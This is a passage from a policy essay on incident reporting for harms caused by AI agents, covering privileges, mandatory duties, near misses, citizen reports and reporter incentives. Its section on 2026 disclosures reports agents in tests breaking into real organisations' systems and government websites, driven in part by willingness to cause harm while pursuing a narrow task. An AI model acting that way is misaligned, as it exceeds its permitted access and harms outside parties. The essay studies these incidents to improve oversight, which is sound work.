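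In the example, a privilege would help more than a safe harbor. If the receiver kept the report secret and no court could obtain it, reporting would not make the shops any more likely to learn whose agent it was. Reporting would then cost $12,000 more than staying silent, instead of $93,200 more. The $12,000 is staff time and lost profit, minus the value of the help received.

A serious objection is that it works only because the shops remain uninformed. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have already used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

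Defenders of a privilege can reply that it covers the report but not the facts. The retailer's instruction and logs would exist whether or not it reported, so a court could still order the retailer to produce them. Without a privilege, firms that expect opponents to use their reports in court may also keep fewer records, and the victims would lose the evidence anyway. These arguments are good when the victims know whom to sue, but the shops don't, and the logs may be gone before they find out.

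As a compromise, the receiver could tell the supplier that an agent caused the slowdown, without naming the retailer, and ask the retailer to keep its logs. For serious injuries, such as the hypothermia of the landlord's tenant, a court could order the receiver to release the name. This exception would discourage some reports of serious harm, but a legal duty to report could cover those cases.

### Mandatory duties

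Legal duties can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite research that found an average of 10.1 percent fewer identity theft complaints when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. One possible reason is that the duty deterred unsafe practices.

Duties to report can also lead companies to disclose as little as possible. When US rules on vehicle defects were vague, car makers denied that defects existed and gave the regulator misleading answers. One later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were not safety issues. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

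The loophole is a reason to write reporting duties precisely rather than abandon them. When an agent follows its instructions and causes harm, the duty to report should depend on the effect. For example, a company could be required to report any agent action that cost an outside party more than a set amount. The company could then report without admitting to a malfunction. Wei and Heim also suggest letting companies send a short first notice and add details later.

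Gailmard and colleagues would initially require reports only for severe, narrowly defined events and leave the rest to a voluntary system. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but reporting would probably remain voluntary for most cases in which an agent followed its instructions and caused harm.

A duty to report also has little effect if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. Suppose reports are secret and privileged, so that the retailer loses $12,000 by reporting. If there is a 2 percent chance that anyone discovers that it didn't report, the fine has to exceed $600,000 before reporting becomes cheaper. If the supplier could trace agents and the chance were 50 percent, a fine of just over $24,000 would be enough. Half the time, the shops would also learn whose agent it was and could sue without the report.

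GovAI includes better tracing among its seven recommendations of September 2026:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to attribute agents;
- specify what data frontier developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports;
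- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Attribution and data preservation would help most when an agent causes harm by doing what it was told, because they make it riskier not to report the harm and don't depend on anyone deciding that the agent failed. But the data preservation rule applies to frontier developers, so the retailer could still delete its logs.

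### Near misses

Reporting a near miss is safer than reporting harm because nobody has a loss to sue over. If the supplier's engineers block the retailer's agent before any shop loses a sale, the retailer could describe the careless instruction at little risk. According to Wei and Heim, researchers agree that organisations should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

Whoever receives the reports might struggle with the volume. One estimate from medicine is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, if agents caused 100 harmful events a month, there would be up to 30,000 near misses. Frontier developers alone could submit a great many reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, although many may have involved no outside party.

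Other industries deal with this by filtering reports in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one, so national bodies can pass on only the cases others could learn from. Makers of agent software could filter their customers' reports in the same way. If a maker received a thousand reports of agents making too many requests, it might send the national system one description of the default setting responsible. Some makers might prefer to hide a bad default, so deployers would also need a way to report directly to the national system.

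### Reports from the people harmed

The supplier and the shops gain nothing by keeping quiet about harm, so they need less persuading to report it. CSET calls reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups "citizen reporting".

People tend to complain to the company closest to them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had reported problems with products had told a retailer or service provider, 26 percent a manufacturer and only 10 percent a government agency. A government form could therefore miss most complaints unless companies forwarded them. But the poll covered customers, and a shop harmed by someone else's agent may have no company to complain to.

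Reports from outsiders are also hard to verify. A supplier could mistake an ordinary script for an agent, or a competitor could invent an incident. AI tools make false reports easy to write, as curl's maintainer found with reports of security flaws. Whoever receives a report can limit the damage by preserving logs, looking for other evidence, and not naming a company until someone has confirmed its role.

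Transluce's *Incident Investigations* already publishes uncertain cases in a similar way. In October 2026, its volunteer blog described a possible new agent task, searching historical newspapers through the service urlquery, and listed the model and operator as unknown.

Reports from several groups can also supply information that the others lack. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent. Reports of agent incidents would be harder to match, since the person reporting may not know which agent was involved, whereas a pilot who hits a bird usually knows which aircraft was.

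### Separate channels for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an organisation that might fine them. The table applies the seven dimensions they use to describe reporting systems to two possible channels for AI agents.

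| Dimension | Learning channel | Accountability channel |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent similar harm | Hold someone responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Deployers, employees, platforms and harmed people, to a body that cannot punish them | Developers and some deployers, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Safety and violations of rights |
| Level of harm | Near misses and smaller losses | Death, injury and large losses |
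| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | The regulator knows who reported |
| What happens next | Follow-up questions and public alerts | Investigation and possible penalties |

Most cases in which an agent follows its instructions and causes harm would belong in the learning channel. If the harm included a serious injury, the developer or deployer would have to report it to the regulator, but an employee could still describe it confidentially.

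CSET proposes a similar hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. It argues that any one of these misses too much on its own, and that a central authority should set minimum requirements for all three so that the data are comparable. Without such an authority, reporting requirements can overlap, as some do in US cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 of them.

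A voluntary reporting channel may go unused. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined the rail system modelled on ASRS, and some left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers, who compete intensely, may be just as reluctant. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments can build reporting systems in stages, without necessarily creating new agencies or spending heavily. Starting with one industry would also show whether companies will take part.

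### Why companies disclosed incidents in 2026

Several companies published accounts of their agents' misconduct in 2026. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose its agents' breach of Hugging Face, which had already announced it. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own test. The agents had also reached a customer of Modal Labs, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a senior executive there for more details.

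OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had entered real systems. According to BTW Media, Anthropic stopped the tests on 23 July, told the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later.

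BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Fear that they would go public therefore cannot fully explain why Anthropic started looking. But once Anthropic had told them, any of the three could have published, which made staying silent riskier. Anthropic may also have expected questions about its own tests after OpenAI's announcement, and admitting a problem is less embarrassing when a competitor has just done so.

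Anthropic withheld some information, describing one of the models only as an internal research model. It later disclosed a fourth case that its review had missed, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Anthropic had first described the other three cases as closer to operational failure than misalignment. On 31 August it added two alignment problems to that explanation, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). Another reason to let reporters add to a first notice is that a company's first explanation can be sincere but wrong.

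In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) describes them as agents meddling with government websites during testing. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, but this gave it little protection because US officials soon discussed the visa applications publicly.

Testing contractors face a different pressure because the companies they test are also their customers. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security-testing company, ran the test environments behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing, "out of respect for their respective processes". But Irregular was well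 placed to see that several customers had similar problems, and a confidential channel would have let it warn others without naming a customer.

When an alignment evaluation by Trajectory Labs led agents to probe Epoch AI's website, Epoch AI reported the incident itself. It could name Trajectory Labs and describe what the agents had done because it had its own server logs, an audience and no customer to protect. Trajectory Labs, which knows what the agents were told to do, does not appear to have published a separate account.

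Being able to publish matters less when the affected party does not know whose agents are involved, as in the DseWiki takeover. *OpenAI Denies Coverup After Rogue Swarm of Agents Reportedly Targeted a Second Site* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports OpenAI's denial. Willison (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation explaining that it then searched its own sites for similar activity and found some.

The disclosures therefore give some support to the idea that companies report when others already know, or when a competitor's announcement prompts them to look. They are weak evidence about whether companies would report harm from agents that followed their instructions, because these agents had plainly done things their developers did not want, and no company had to admit to harm it was profiting from.

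### Which incentives suit which reporter

| Reporter | What discourages a report | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors | A duty to report serious harm, with rules on tracing agents and keeping data |
| Deployer | It profits from the agent's action and may be the only party that knows | Confidentiality, waived fines for a first report, and technical help |
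| Employee | Fear of losing their job | A confidential channel outside the company and protection against dismissal |
| Platform, such as a website or API provider | Staff time, and admitting that its service slows down easily | Anonymised publication, and alerts about agents causing trouble elsewhere |
| Harmed person | Not knowing that an agent was involved, or whom to tell | A simple form that requires no proof of fault, and help with tracing the agent |

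Kolt and Brass also suggest that developers post a kind of bond. Each company would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as long as it took part in good faith. This could work for a handful of large developers, but collecting deposits from every shop that uses an agent would be impractical.

Employees may need more than a promise of anonymity. Wei and Heim report that fear of reprisals persists even in anonymous systems. They also note that unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, whereas the AI industry has almost no unions. Professional associations could fill part of this role, for example by helping engineers remove identifying details from their reports.

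Deployers are the hardest group to persuade, but platforms could help reach them. Once the supplier has reported the slowdown, the receiver could ask it to send a notice to every customer that used its API during that time. The notice could offer confidentiality and waived fines to anyone who replied within 30 days with their agent's instruction and logs. The retailer would then know that someone was investigating and that its failure to report might be discovered.
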